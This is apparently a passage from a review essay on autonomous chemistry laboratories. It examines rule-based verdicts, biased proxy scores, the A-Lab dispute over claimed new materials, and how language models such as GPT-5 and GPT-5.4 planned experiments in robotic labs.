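Dai and colleagues write that in the diversification work the program made essentially the same decisions as a medicinal chemist would have. A referee asked them to count the correct and incorrect verdicts for each instrument, and they pointed to the records of individual experiments in the supplement. For the 18 host–guest mixtures, these records include the results of repeating each reaction by hand and analysing it with a stronger NMR instrument. A count from these records shows what the program would have selected under different rules.

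| Rule | Mixtures selected | Identified complex | Probable but unidentified structure | No clear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass NMR | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pass mass spectrometry | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass both (the rule used) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass either | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| No rule | 18 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Requiring mixtures to pass both the mass spectrometry and NMR tests eliminated every false hit but also excluded four of the six identified complexes. One fell apart in the mass spectrometer, and another appeared to have too many NMR peaks because the benchtop instrument could not resolve them properly. The other two were mixed with a lot of unreacted starting material, so a chemist might have missed them too. The supplement lists two mixtures as passing the mass test with only one matching charge, although the published rule required two. This did not affect the selection because both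 mixtures failed the NMR test.

The strict rule makes sense if repeating false hits would waste too many reactions. Accepting a pass on either instrument would have added seven mixtures, four of them with no clear structure, and repeating each of those four six times would have wasted 24 reactions. But the chemists had set out to "expect the unexpected", and both structures that the program accepted were already known. The strict rule also rejected the most unexpected result, mixture 9. Its clean NMR spectrum suggested a symmetrical structure, but no mass on the list matched. The chemists could not identify it by hand either, and they failed to grow crystals for X-ray analysis.

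### The referee's objection

Referee 2 wrote that the system "would not be able to adapt to changes in chemistry or objectives" unless the operator redefined the rules. The referee argued that autonomy requires the flexibility to handle unexpected findings, and that this program only made yes-or-no decisions that triggered automated steps. Referee 3 made a similar complaint and called the system "automation".

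Dai and colleagues replied that they set the rules once for each workflow, not for each reaction. The program could therefore respond, to some extent, to results they had not predicted. They said that the host–guest rules would also work in a search for molecular knots or enzyme-like cages. They knew of no platform that could move between different fields of chemistry without human input, and did not think a fully general solution was possible. They also pointed out that users of Bayesian optimization often set the objective by hand.

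The reply shows that the system was no less flexible than comparable ones, but the referee's description of it was still correct. Dai and colleagues said that a new type of chemistry would need only adjustments to the program's parameters. Yet a person had to recognize that the NMR test used in the first application did not suit the second. They replaced that test, which measured how much the spectrum had changed, with one that counted the spectrum's peaks.

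After the revision, Referee 2 found most of the answers compelling, but Referee 1 said that trained undergraduates could do the same work in a similar time by following a checklist. Dai and colleagues answered that the robots could work around the clock and the program needed only seconds to decide. They had already conceded that an expert would make better decisions, though much more slowly. They also withdrew the phrase "fully autonomous", because people had set the objectives.

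### A goal without a quantity to maximize

Dai and colleagues say their workflows are not closed loops because they are not optimization processes. The first two applications do qualify under the broader definition in Section 1, because the verdicts determined which reactions came next. In the diversification screen, the six verdicts allowed 64 possible sets of reactions for the next stage, all drawn from a list the chemists had written.

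The program's goal was to find products that passed the tests and could be made again. Unlike an objective function, its pass-or-fail rule did not rank the products that passed. In the diversification work, one product accounted for 100% of the chromatograph signal and another for 64%, and both received a 1. The program also did nothing to increase the number of passes. It ran every reaction on the first list and then dropped the failures.

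The thiourea that failed the first screen illustrates the difference. The chemists saw traces of the desired product and thought heavily optimized conditions might produce more. A simplex program could have started from those traces and adjusted the temperature or time to raise the yield. The rule-based program had no way to try different conditions, so it abandoned the reaction.

The program also learned nothing from one reaction that it could use in another. In the final stage of the diversification work, all six reactions that started from ureas passed, while three of the four that started from thioureas failed. A chemist might suspect that the sulphur was interfering with the metal catalysts and change the next batch. Bayesian optimization could also have lowered its predictions for other thioureas, if someone had included the type of starting material as a variable.

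By King's definition, this program was an agent only in a weak sense. Dropping failures saved chemicals and instrument time for reactions more likely to yield something useful. But the program never used its results to decide which of two possible experiments was more promising, which even the crude one-step rule in Section 1 does.

### Who was exploring?

At one stage of the review, the paper was titled "Cooperative Mobile Robots for Autonomous Synthetic Chemistry". The word "exploratory" was added later, and it describes the chemists' part of the work better than the program's. When Referee 1 complained that the program simply tested all the available reactions, Dai and colleagues answered that this would be impossible, because a chemical database listed 2.1 million compounds containing the structure of just one of their ingredients. But the chemists had reduced those possibilities to 18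 mixtures themselves, and the program then ran all 18.

The program did explore in a narrower sense, because nobody had specified in advance which of the 110 structures would form in which mixture. It could also test their function. In the review file, Dai and colleagues say that no one had previously reported cyclohexanol binding inside this zinc cage, but they did not present this as a discovery because a similar iron cage was already known to hold it.

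Referee 1 argued that discovery is an optimization problem, with novelty as the quantity to maximize. Dai and colleagues replied that the program would need to calculate novelty from the NMR and mass data, and that they knew of no way to do this. Referee 2 was concerned that the study had no benchmark or hypothesis and would have counted any chemical outcome as a success. Adam's experiments could at least count against the hypothesis they tested.

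A program could flag possible surprises without a general measure of novelty. An unforeseen structure might produce a clean NMR spectrum with no matching mass, and a third verdict could have flagged that combination for a chemist. In this study, it would have flagged five mixtures: the unidentified one, the known complex that fell apart in the mass spectrometer, and three with no clear structure. People would still have had to write the rule in advance and investigate the five mixtures themselves. Cooper has suggested using language models to connect the program to the scientific literature, which might help it detect unusual results.

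## When the measurement is not the goal: the A-Lab dispute

An optimizer's score and a rule-based program's pass-or-fail verdict both depend on a measurement, which is usually a proxy for what the researchers want. The chemist with the heated tube wants a bottle of pure product, but her program raises a percentage calculated from a light signal. Relying on a proxy can go wrong in three ways.

The proxy may diverge from the goal. For example, the program may measure yield correctly, but the highest-yielding runs also produce a tar that the researcher can't remove from the product. The instrument may also misread, because an ageing detector can give a weaker signal for the same mixture. Finally, the analysis may misinterpret a correct reading. If a by-product gives the same kind of light signal as the product, the program counts the total signal as product. Replacing the detector would fix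 only the second problem, the weakened signal.

### A loop that follows a biased score

Suppose the chemist starts a new reaction with a fixed time and seven possible temperatures. A by-product forms at high temperatures and gives as strong a signal as the product, so the program's score is the sum of the two.

| Temperature | True yield | By-product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 30% | 0% | 30% |
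| 50 °C | 42% | 1% | 43% |
| 60 °C | 53% | 3% | 56% |
| 70 °C | 60% | 8% | 68% |
| 80 °C | 50% | 24% | 74% |
| 90 °C | 35% | 45% | 80% |
| 100 °C | 17% | 70% | 87% |

The score rises at every step, so any competent search ends at 100 °C, where the true yield is the lowest in the table. If the chemist had picked a temperature at random, her expected yield would have been 41%, the average of the seven.

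Testing more temperatures makes the result worse. If she tests three at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected true yield is 33%. With five it is 23%, and with all seven it is 17%. The score ranks the temperatures correctly up to 70 °C, but a longer search is more likely to end up where the bias is largest.

### How the A-Lab chose and made its targets

The dispute over the A-Lab's score began in November 2023, when Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. They have since amended the article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, which claims 36 compounds out of 57 from the same experiments.

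The researchers chose the targets with the help of a filtering program. They started from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, and checked it against a similar one from Google DeepMind. They kept compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable and were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of known structures. They dropped compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the researchers picked targets from this group based on which ingredients they could easily get.

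For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, based on the recipes for similar known materials. A second model proposed a furnace temperature. The first model had learned from scientific text, but it could only suggest ingredients for a target that people had chosen, so it was not a general planner. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray instrument.

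If none of these recipes produced a powder that was more than half target material, another algorithm revised them. It assumed that solids react two at a time, and that a reaction stalls if an early step releases most of the available energy. It first tried the same ingredients at 300 °C below the original temperature to identify what formed before the final product, then raised the temperature in steps of 100 °C. It recorded every reaction between two solids and chose new ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful ones.

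For example, the first route to the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ went through two phosphates that left only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom to drive the final step. The algorithm found a route that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. Overall, the algorithm improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced none.

### How the A-Lab scored a powder

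A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The angles depend on the spacing of the atoms, and the heights of the peaks depend on which elements occupy which positions. In a mixture, the patterns of all the compounds overlap.

Szymanski and colleagues trained a neural network for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that shared its elements. The network identified the compounds in a powder and estimated the amount of each. A second program then ran a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The A-Lab used the target's share of the powder from this fit as the yield.

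The claim to have made new materials therefore rested on two proxies. A compound counted as new if it was absent from databases, and as successfully made if the measurement fit a calculated pattern well.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly within days. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full reanalysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 41 claimed compounds and two more that the A-Lab had made only after people reground and reheated the powders. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the powder. The table lists the problems they found in the other 36.

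| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to mean anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted order of the atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one problem, and only one compound had none. Leeman and colleagues had to recover the data from published graphs, so they did not claim their fits were definitive, but some of the original fits were bad enough that this limitation hardly matters. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's model left several large peaks unexplained. A mixture of four known substances, two of them unreacted ingredients, accounted for all the obvious peaks.

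The fault was in the analysis, since the critics did not dispute the X-ray measurements. The refinement program minimized the difference between the measured and calculated patterns, which is a proxy for a correct identification. A missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can worsen the fit by the same amount, but the wrong shape may be harmless, while the missing peak may mean that the whole model is wrong.

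The most common problem concerned disorder. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions more or less at random, instead of each having its own. Disorder is difficult to calculate, so the Materials Project represents every compound as ordered. It can list an ordered compound as "theoretical" when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

For example, the predicted ordered structure of the target Mg₃NiO₄ should produce a peak near 21°, but the A-Lab's pattern has none. The crystal's measured spacing was 4.203 ångströms, compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. That is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as one would expect if nickel had randomly replaced a quarter of the magnesium. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

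A better analysis of the same pattern would have caught the mistake in that case, but not for a target containing lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical patterns, which made the pattern itself an inadequate proxy. Leeman and colleagues found that a known disordered compound, related to the pigment Naples yellow, and some tin oxide explained the data.

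Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had probably made three of its targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, too late to appear in the 2021 copy of the structure database that DeepMind had used. Of the three, only CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose recipe the algorithm had improved, had convincing X-ray evidence. The method for revising recipes may therefore have been better than the scores that guided it.

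Wrong scores could also have harmed the search. The A-Lab stopped revising recipes for a target once the measured yield passed 50%, so a false pass would have ended work on a compound the lab had not made. A misidentified powder could have added a false reaction to the record that the algorithm used for all the other targets.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach was interesting and worthy of high-level publication but seemed better suited to molecules. Changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, whereas one element can replace another in an inorganic solid without changing the structure.

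### The reply and the amended article

Gerbrand Ceder, who supervised the project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he presented new evidence that the A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

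This is a fair defence of the experiment but a weak defence of the result, because readers had taken the 41 compounds as discoveries. Evidence about composition is also limited, because most methods average it over the sample, and a mixture of unreacted ingredients can have the same average composition as the target.

The amended article makes a narrower claim.

| | Original | Amended |
|---|---|---|
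| Targets made | 41 of 58 (71%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports | None known for 52 of the 58 targets | Same or closely related compositions reported for many targets |

The title no longer contains the word "novel", and the abstract no longer uses it for the A-Lab's own compounds, although a one-sentence summary in the PubMed Central copy still refers to 41 novel compounds. "New" now means that the target was not in the training data of the recipe-writing models. The main text also states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

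Szymanski and colleagues refitted all the patterns by hand and checked whether known compounds could explain them. They report that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. In the four inconclusive cases, X-rays alone could not separate the target from other known compounds. (The 36 successes are not the same set as the 36 compounds in the critics' table, which included two made with human help and left out the seven low-yield samples.)

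The amendment drops the novelty claim that the critics attacked. Whether the A-Lab made its targets now depends partly on whether a disordered version of a compound counts. If it does, a magnesium nickel oxide with the right proportions is a success. Leeman and colleagues reject this standard because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, and because the predicted order was often the only thing that made the compound new. Their objection is persuasive when the claim is discovery, but the looser standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can find a recipe for a given composition, provided that everyone knows it is being used.

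### What a loop can notice, and which checks work

A fixed loop detects a broken instrument or a misidentified powder only if someone has programmed a check for it. The program with the biased score treats 87% at 100 °C as the best result so far. The A-Lab did have checks. Its neural network estimated its confidence by running 100 altered copies of itself and counting how many agreed, and people took over when the automated fit was poor. But copies trained on the same simulated patterns can all make the same mistake, and a good fit does not rule out another compound that fits equally well.

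Replicates (repeated runs of the same experiment) can catch the lucky readings and drift described in Section 2, but they don't reveal a constant bias. If the chemist repeated the run at 100 °C ten times, she would get about 87% each time and might trust the number more. A second batch of the A-Lab's powder would have given much the same pattern and probably the same wrong identification.

A second instrument helps if it has different weaknesses from the first. A chromatograph that separates the by-product from the product would show the chemist her true yield of 17%. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some metals that X-ray diffraction can't, so it could test for order in some of the disputed compounds. In the mobile-robot work in Section 5, requiring two instruments to agree removed the false hits among the host–guest mixtures, but also several real ones.

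A program can also test a rival explanation. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking whether known materials, including disordered ones and leftover ingredients, explain a pattern as well as the new compound does. If they do, the result does not count as a discovery. Someone still has to think of which known materials to test and supply their structures, and many known disordered compounds are missing from the main database.

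Human review is slower but can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated. It works best on held-out results, which the researchers select at random and do not use to tune the program. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to analyse every sample, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one. A small sample can still expose a common fault. A crystallographer who looked at five randomly chosen fits from the 36 in the critics' table would have had about a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the 18 very poor ones. Finding one would have been a good reason to check the other 31.

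## From parameter ranges to goals stated in words

In all the closed loops described so far, people specified before the first experiment what the program could vary. This is specialist work even when the optimizer is free to download. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, point out that someone has to connect the optimizer to the equipment, configure and maintain the campaign, and interpret the program's choices. That usually takes programming skill and knowledge of Bayesian optimization, which many chemists don't have. A language model can start from a goal stated in a sentence instead, but the sentence is short because it leaves most of the decisions open, and someone or something still has to make them.

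### One problem specified twice

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which has its own automated laboratory. The goal was to improve one of several important classes of reaction. The published result concerns Chan–Lam coupling, in which copper helps join a boronic acid (here, a ring-shaped carbon fragment carrying boron) to a nitrogen compound. Yields have usually been low when the nitrogen compound is a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule that drug chemists often use.

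According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, the prompts were broad questions about whether a high-level strategy, such as widening the range of usable starting materials, could improve a given class of reaction. A Bayesian optimizer would have needed a much more detailed input file. The middle column of the table reconstructs that file from the second round of experiments, which Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report in detail in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*. The right-hand column shows who made each decision when the project started from a goal stated in a sentence.

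| Decision | Optimizer's file | Who decided in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Chan–Lam coupling | People |
| Starting materials | 12 primary sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids, in all 96 pairs | GPT-5.4 chose sulfonamides; chemists then told it to keep them |
| Variables | Amounts of TEMPO and copper; copper source, base, solvent, temperature | GPT-5.4 proposed oxidants after chemists asked for new conditions |
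| Ranges | TEMPO 0.25 to 2 equivalents; copper 2.5 to 40 mol% | GPT-5.4 and Maria, with corrections by chemists |
| Constraint | No dimethyl sulfoxide as solvent | Chemists |
| Objective | Share of pairs with a yield above 30% | Not in the prompt |
| Budget | 52 sets of conditions on 96 pairs, or 4,992 reactions | Probably the laboratory's capacity, since GPT-5.4 planned rounds of about 5,000 |
| Which idea to test | Already settled | Chemists, from a list that GPT-5.4 had ranked |
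| Whether it worked | Compare the objective with the control | People, after repeating reactions by hand and asking outside experts |

TEMPO is a stable molecule that acts as a mild oxidant. One equivalent means one molecule of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide, and 20 mol% copper means one copper atom for every five sulfonamide molecules.

The file looks easy to write only because its first variable already contains the answer. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, Molecule.one's project lead, writing as sjastrzebski, says chemists had not considered TEMPO as a systematic way to raise the yield. An optimizer given only copper, base, solvent and temperature could have adjusted them for months without adding an oxidant, just as the program with the heated tube could never have changed the solvent.

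Once oxidants were on the list, however, an ordinary screen was enough to find the best one. The first round tested 53 sets of conditions, including ten oxidants, on all 96 pairs. Rzymkowski and colleagues note that one of the reaction's inventors had already tried TEMPO in an early study, on a few examples of each type of compound, but that later chemists mostly used air. GPT-5.4's main contribution was therefore to add a neglected option to the variables being tested.

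### From a sentence to machine commands

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to turn some of that text into actions. The software gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a program that runs code or a command that controls a pump. When the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a set format, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

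In the heated-tube example, the chemist asks for more product, and the model might find a paper in which another solvent doubled the yield of a similar reaction. The model plans to test two solvents at three temperatures, looks up the commands in the pump's manual and writes code for the six runs. The software sends the commands to the equipment and returns six yields. The model reads them, then either plans more runs or reports an answer.

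Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist, the 2023 system mentioned in Section 1, in this way. According to *AutoLabs* (2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory paper about a later system, Coscientist's planner used the language model GPT-4 to break a synthesis goal into steps, retrieve the hardware documentation, and send commands to cloud laboratories and liquid-handling robots. Retrieving the documentation matters because a command with one wrong word may not run, and the model may not have been trained on a particular robot's manual. People had to connect the tools and equipment first. Möller and colleagues say that Coscientist designed, planned and carried out chemical experiments, but that such demonstrations remain tied to setups tailored to particular tasks and platforms.

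In AutoLabs, the user describes an experiment to a supervisor, a language model that passes the work to other language models with narrower jobs. One prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous, and others calculate quantities, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating and stirring, and write out the procedure. A model can call ordinary functions to do arithmetic. One test request is for 2 millilitres of a mixture containing 0.025 moles of sulphuric acid per litre, made from a stock with 0.5 moles per litre. The system has to calculate that each vial needs 0.1 millilitres of the stock.

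Another model then checks the procedure for mistakes and can revise it up to five times. The last step, writing the file that drives the robot, uses mostly conventional rule-based code. The developers found that this code made no errors, whereas a language model might.

The developers also compared 20 versions of the system on five experiments, using procedures written by people as the standard. On complex tasks, errors in chemical amounts were over 85% smaller in versions with a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. On difficult syntheses, the best procedures scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means every step is present and correct. A fixed loop rarely makes the kinds of errors that remained. Its optimizer may choose a poor temperature, but it can't leave out the heating step, because people wrote that step into the equipment's routine.

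### How the Chan–Lam project reached TEMPO

The Chan–Lam project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March 2026 to sharing the results with outside experts on 4 June. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning is rewritten and may be tidier than the original, but it still shows many changes of direction. GPT-5.4 began with environmentally friendly solvents, then considered boric acid as an additive. It initially set sulfonamides aside because they might make the products hard to identify, but returned to them after finding a study of 3,904 reactions in which results varied greatly between sulfonamides.

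Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked proposals and told GPT-5.4 to keep the same starting materials but explore different reaction conditions. Its new plans varied the ligands, copper salts, bases and oxidants. They first included TEMPO as an uncertain probe of how the reaction works, without assuming that it would raise the yield. The project lead thinks the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority if fewer experiments had been available. This is a guess, but a laboratory that runs 5,000 reactions in a round can test some unlikely ideas.

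GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four of the top-ranked ones for the laboratory. Maria turned them into detailed instructions, and people made small corrections. The largest correction was to avoid dimethyl sulfoxide, because it might react with some of the stronger oxidants. People also wrote the steering and ranking prompts, prepared materials and kept control of the equipment. OpenAI calls the process "near-autonomous" because of this human involvement.

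The two figures most often repeated in secondary reports, 10,080 reactions and a rise in average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%, match OpenAI's account and the preprint. The averages compare two sets of conditions from the second round, each tested on 96 pairs of starting materials, and do not cover all 10,080 reactions. The number of pairs with a yield above 30% rose from 15 without an added oxidant to 36 with two equivalents of TEMPO and 20 mol% copper. This is a useful improvement to a difficult reaction, though the other 60 pairs still yielded 30% or less.

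The yields are also estimates, based on the strength of a light signal and a calculation of how strongly each product absorbs light. To check them, chemists repeated the reaction by hand on a larger scale with 14 pairs. TEMPO increased the amount of product in 11 and more than doubled it in eight. The chemists had picked the first four pairs because they did well with TEMPO in the screen, which made them a favourable test. The other ten are better evidence because nine of their boronic acids had not been in the screen. TEMPO increased the amount of product in eight of those ten pairs. Other laboratories have yet to reproduce the result.

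### Six rounds in a cloud laboratory

An earlier OpenAI project gave its model less freedom. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open cells (lysate). Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told R&D World that people chose the scientific direction and the objective after discussing several possible problems.

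That objective was the cost per gram of one fluorescent protein. People also wrote the list of reagents, the permitted volumes, the plate layout and the programs that ran the robots. GPT-5 decided what went into each reaction. Its design for a plate had 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out. The robots ran the accepted plates and returned the amount of protein in each reaction. GPT-5 then wrote a notebook entry about the results and designed the next plates. People changed the setup several times during the project.

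| Round | Plates | What people changed or supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Adjusted stock solutions to reduce differences between repeats |
| 1 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 web access, analysis software, fuller data and the paper with the previous best result |
| 4 | 62 | Kept a similar approach |
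| 5 | 128 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric that experts had written |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the six rounds. Smith and colleagues report these as totals for the whole project and count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that a team led by Michael Jewett had reported. The older mixture cost $1,676 per litre and produced 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The new one produced 3.04 grams per litre, so it must have cost about $1,283 per litre. The saving came from both a cheaper mixture and a higher protein yield.

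GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving in the mixture's cost. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the older mixture's cost, and the standard protocol used a smaller, fixed amount of each in every well. Based on the reported costs, these two ingredients account for roughly four-fifths of the saving per litre. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocol, so that part of the saving seems to have come from their decision. GPT-5 found combinations of the other ingredients that still produced plenty of protein.

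People also improved the lysate during the project, and the figures for the older mixture come from the Jewett team's report rather than from a new test with Ginkgo's lysate. Results improved sharply in round 3, but too many things changed at once to show which mattered most. Comparing the old and new mixtures with the same lysate and DNA would have separated some of these effects.

The checking program worked well, and only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 divided by a million when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells received only glucose and ribose from its list. In the other, it used less of a basic buffer than required to make room for more of its own ingredients, and the total volume exceeded the limit. The researchers then added a check to prevent this. Until then, the model could override the required buffer volume, so that requirement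 was not a bound in the sense used in Section 1.

### When the words hide a menu

A request in ordinary language may leave the system very little to decide. One of the AutoLabs test requests is for a set of reactions to make imines, a class of nitrogen compounds. It specifies one starting material, eight possible partners, three concentrations of ammonia and two copies of each reaction, which makes 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 vials. It also gives the total volume and the temperature. The system has to interpret the text, do the arithmetic and lay out the plate, but someone could specify the same experiments with a form and a few drop-down lists. The stated purpose of AutoLabs is to translate instructions into protocols, and it does not claim more than that for these tests.

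The cloud-laboratory project is a harder case because GPT-5 made thousands of real choices. But in the first two rounds, it chose from a list of reagents that people had written. A Bayesian optimizer could have searched the same list, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier machine-learning studies on cell-free protein synthesis. By the definitions in Section 1, GPT-5 acted as the decision rule in a fixed loop. It brought knowledge of biochemistry to the task, but whether such knowledge leads to better experiments than an optimizer would choose is a separate question.

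This changed in round 2. In its notebook entries, GPT-5 had suggested so many missing reagents that the researchers asked it to rank them. They bought the commercially available ones and added them to the list, but most of the suggested enzymes were not sold commercially. Several of the additions ended up in the best mixtures. Some of the suggestions matched ingredients that had been critical to the Jewett team's result, although the researchers had not yet given GPT-5 that paper. An ordinary optimizer could not have suggested new reagents, though people still decided whether to add the ones GPT-5 suggested.

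The project lead at Molecule.one says that GPT-5.4, by contrast, "was not choosing from a fixed menu of additives or conditions". This is true of the stage when it developed ideas, but the choices narrowed when chemists fixed the starting materials and then picked four proposals. By the time the robots started, the project had a list of 53 sets of conditions, and the laboratory ran all of them. A project can therefore begin with an open question and still give its robots a fixed list, so the important questions are who wrote the list and whether the results can lead to a new one.

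### What a goal in words makes possible

The most obvious gain is that a chemist who has never written a robot file could use a system like AutoLabs by describing an experiment in words. The larger projects provide little evidence of this benefit. Chemists wrote the prompts for GPT-5.4, and the cloud-laboratory paper has about 50 authors, many of whom prepared materials, wrote software or ran equipment. People still have to build a laboratory that can act on a goal stated in words.

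There is better evidence that a language model can help when nobody knows which variables to include. In the exploratory chemistry of Section 5, people had to list the candidate structures and write the rules before the robots could begin. GPT-5.4 turned a broad goal into variables, controls and possible explanations for different outcomes. Many of its ideas were weak or had little support in the literature, and the project lead describes some of its chemical reasoning as unclear or simplistic. But chemists could discard a poor proposal with little effort before it reached the laboratory.

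Language models can also suggest changes during a campaign. In round 0 of the protein project, GPT-5's notebook entries criticized the large differences between repeats, which exceeded 40% of the average. People diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others, which reduced the typical difference to 17%. Bayesian optimization can estimate how noisy the measurements are, but it doesn't identify the liquids as a possible cause. After the first Chan–Lam round, the system proposed follow-up tests, which showed that 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO, worked almost as well.

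### An objective nobody wrote down

Anyone can read a fixed loop's objective and check whether the campaign achieved it, even if the objective was badly chosen. The instruction to improve Chan–Lam coupling did not specify a measure of success. According to the project lead, the aim was to improve the reaction for large-scale manufacturing. In GPT-5.4's early plans, this became the goal of making the reaction work broadly with no more than 1 or 2 mol% copper and without a strong base. The winning conditions used 20 mol% copper and more TEMPO than sulfonamide. OpenAI announced the result as an advance in medicinal chemistry and said it does not establish that the method will work under manufacturing conditions.

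These conditions fell short of the early standard but succeeded on yield. Scientists often find something other than what they were looking for, so missing the early standard does not make the finding less real. Rzymkowski and colleagues also report that TEMPO helped at lower copper levels, and that chemists can wash its cheaper relative out of the mixture with water, which would be useful in a factory. But if people can decide what counts as an improvement after seeing the data, a project has more ways to succeed than a campaign with one fixed measure.

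TEMPO's lead did not depend on the choice of measure. Rzymkowski and colleagues ranked the first-round conditions mainly by the share of pairs with a yield above 30%, but TEMPO also had the highest average yield. One of GPT-5.4's plans had stated in advance that an oxidant should not count as helping the copper if it increased the product only while destroying more of the boronic acid. TEMPO passed this test, because at 20 mol% copper, two equivalents of it reduced the main by-product of that destruction from 37.3% to 30.2%. OpenAI also disclosed that experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved one. Without that information, readers could not have told whether TEMPO was the only success among many failures.

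A written objective can still leave some choices open. GPT-5 was told to minimize the cost per gram of protein, but not which type of container to optimize for. The robots searched in plates with 384 small wells, while the $422 per gram result came from retesting selected mixtures in larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction. In the small wells, the $422 mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, slightly more than the roughly 0.25 grams reported for the older mixture. Another mixture cost slightly more in tubes, at $430 per gram, but made 0.72 grams per litre in the wells. A laboratory that runs its reactions in plates would probably prefer that mixture.

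## Do language models choose better experiments?

A language model may pick a good experiment because of prior knowledge or because it has learned from the campaign. Prior knowledge comes from training on many papers, and it can make even the first suggestion better than a random one. Learning from the campaign means changing the next suggestion in response to the results so far. The difference matters to a chemist paying for a closed loop. If the model had only prior knowledge, the loop would add nothing, because she could ask for all the suggestions on the first day and run them as a list.

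In most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, newer language models found good conditions in fewer experiments than Bayesian optimization. Much of this advantage seems to come from the models' prior knowledge, and some from how researchers set up the optimizer. There is less evidence that the models learn well from results. In a trial on real equipment, a team of chemists did better than the model.

### Shuffling the results

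Suppose the chemist with the heated tube asks a model to choose among her 42 experiments. Before each request, she secretly rearranges the yields in the table of past results.

| Experiment | True yield | Shuffled yield |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C, 10 min | 41% | 58% |
| 70 °C, 10 min | 52% | 41% |
| 80 °C, 10 min | 49% | 61% |
| 70 °C, 15 min | 58% | 49% |
| 70 °C, 20 min | 61% | 52% |

The shuffled column contains the same five yields, so their average and spread are unchanged, but it no longer shows which settings work. A model that learns from results should try longer reaction times when given the true yields, but stay near 80 °C and 10 minutes and end up with a worse product when given the shuffled ones. If it finds equally good conditions either way, the true results didn't help it.

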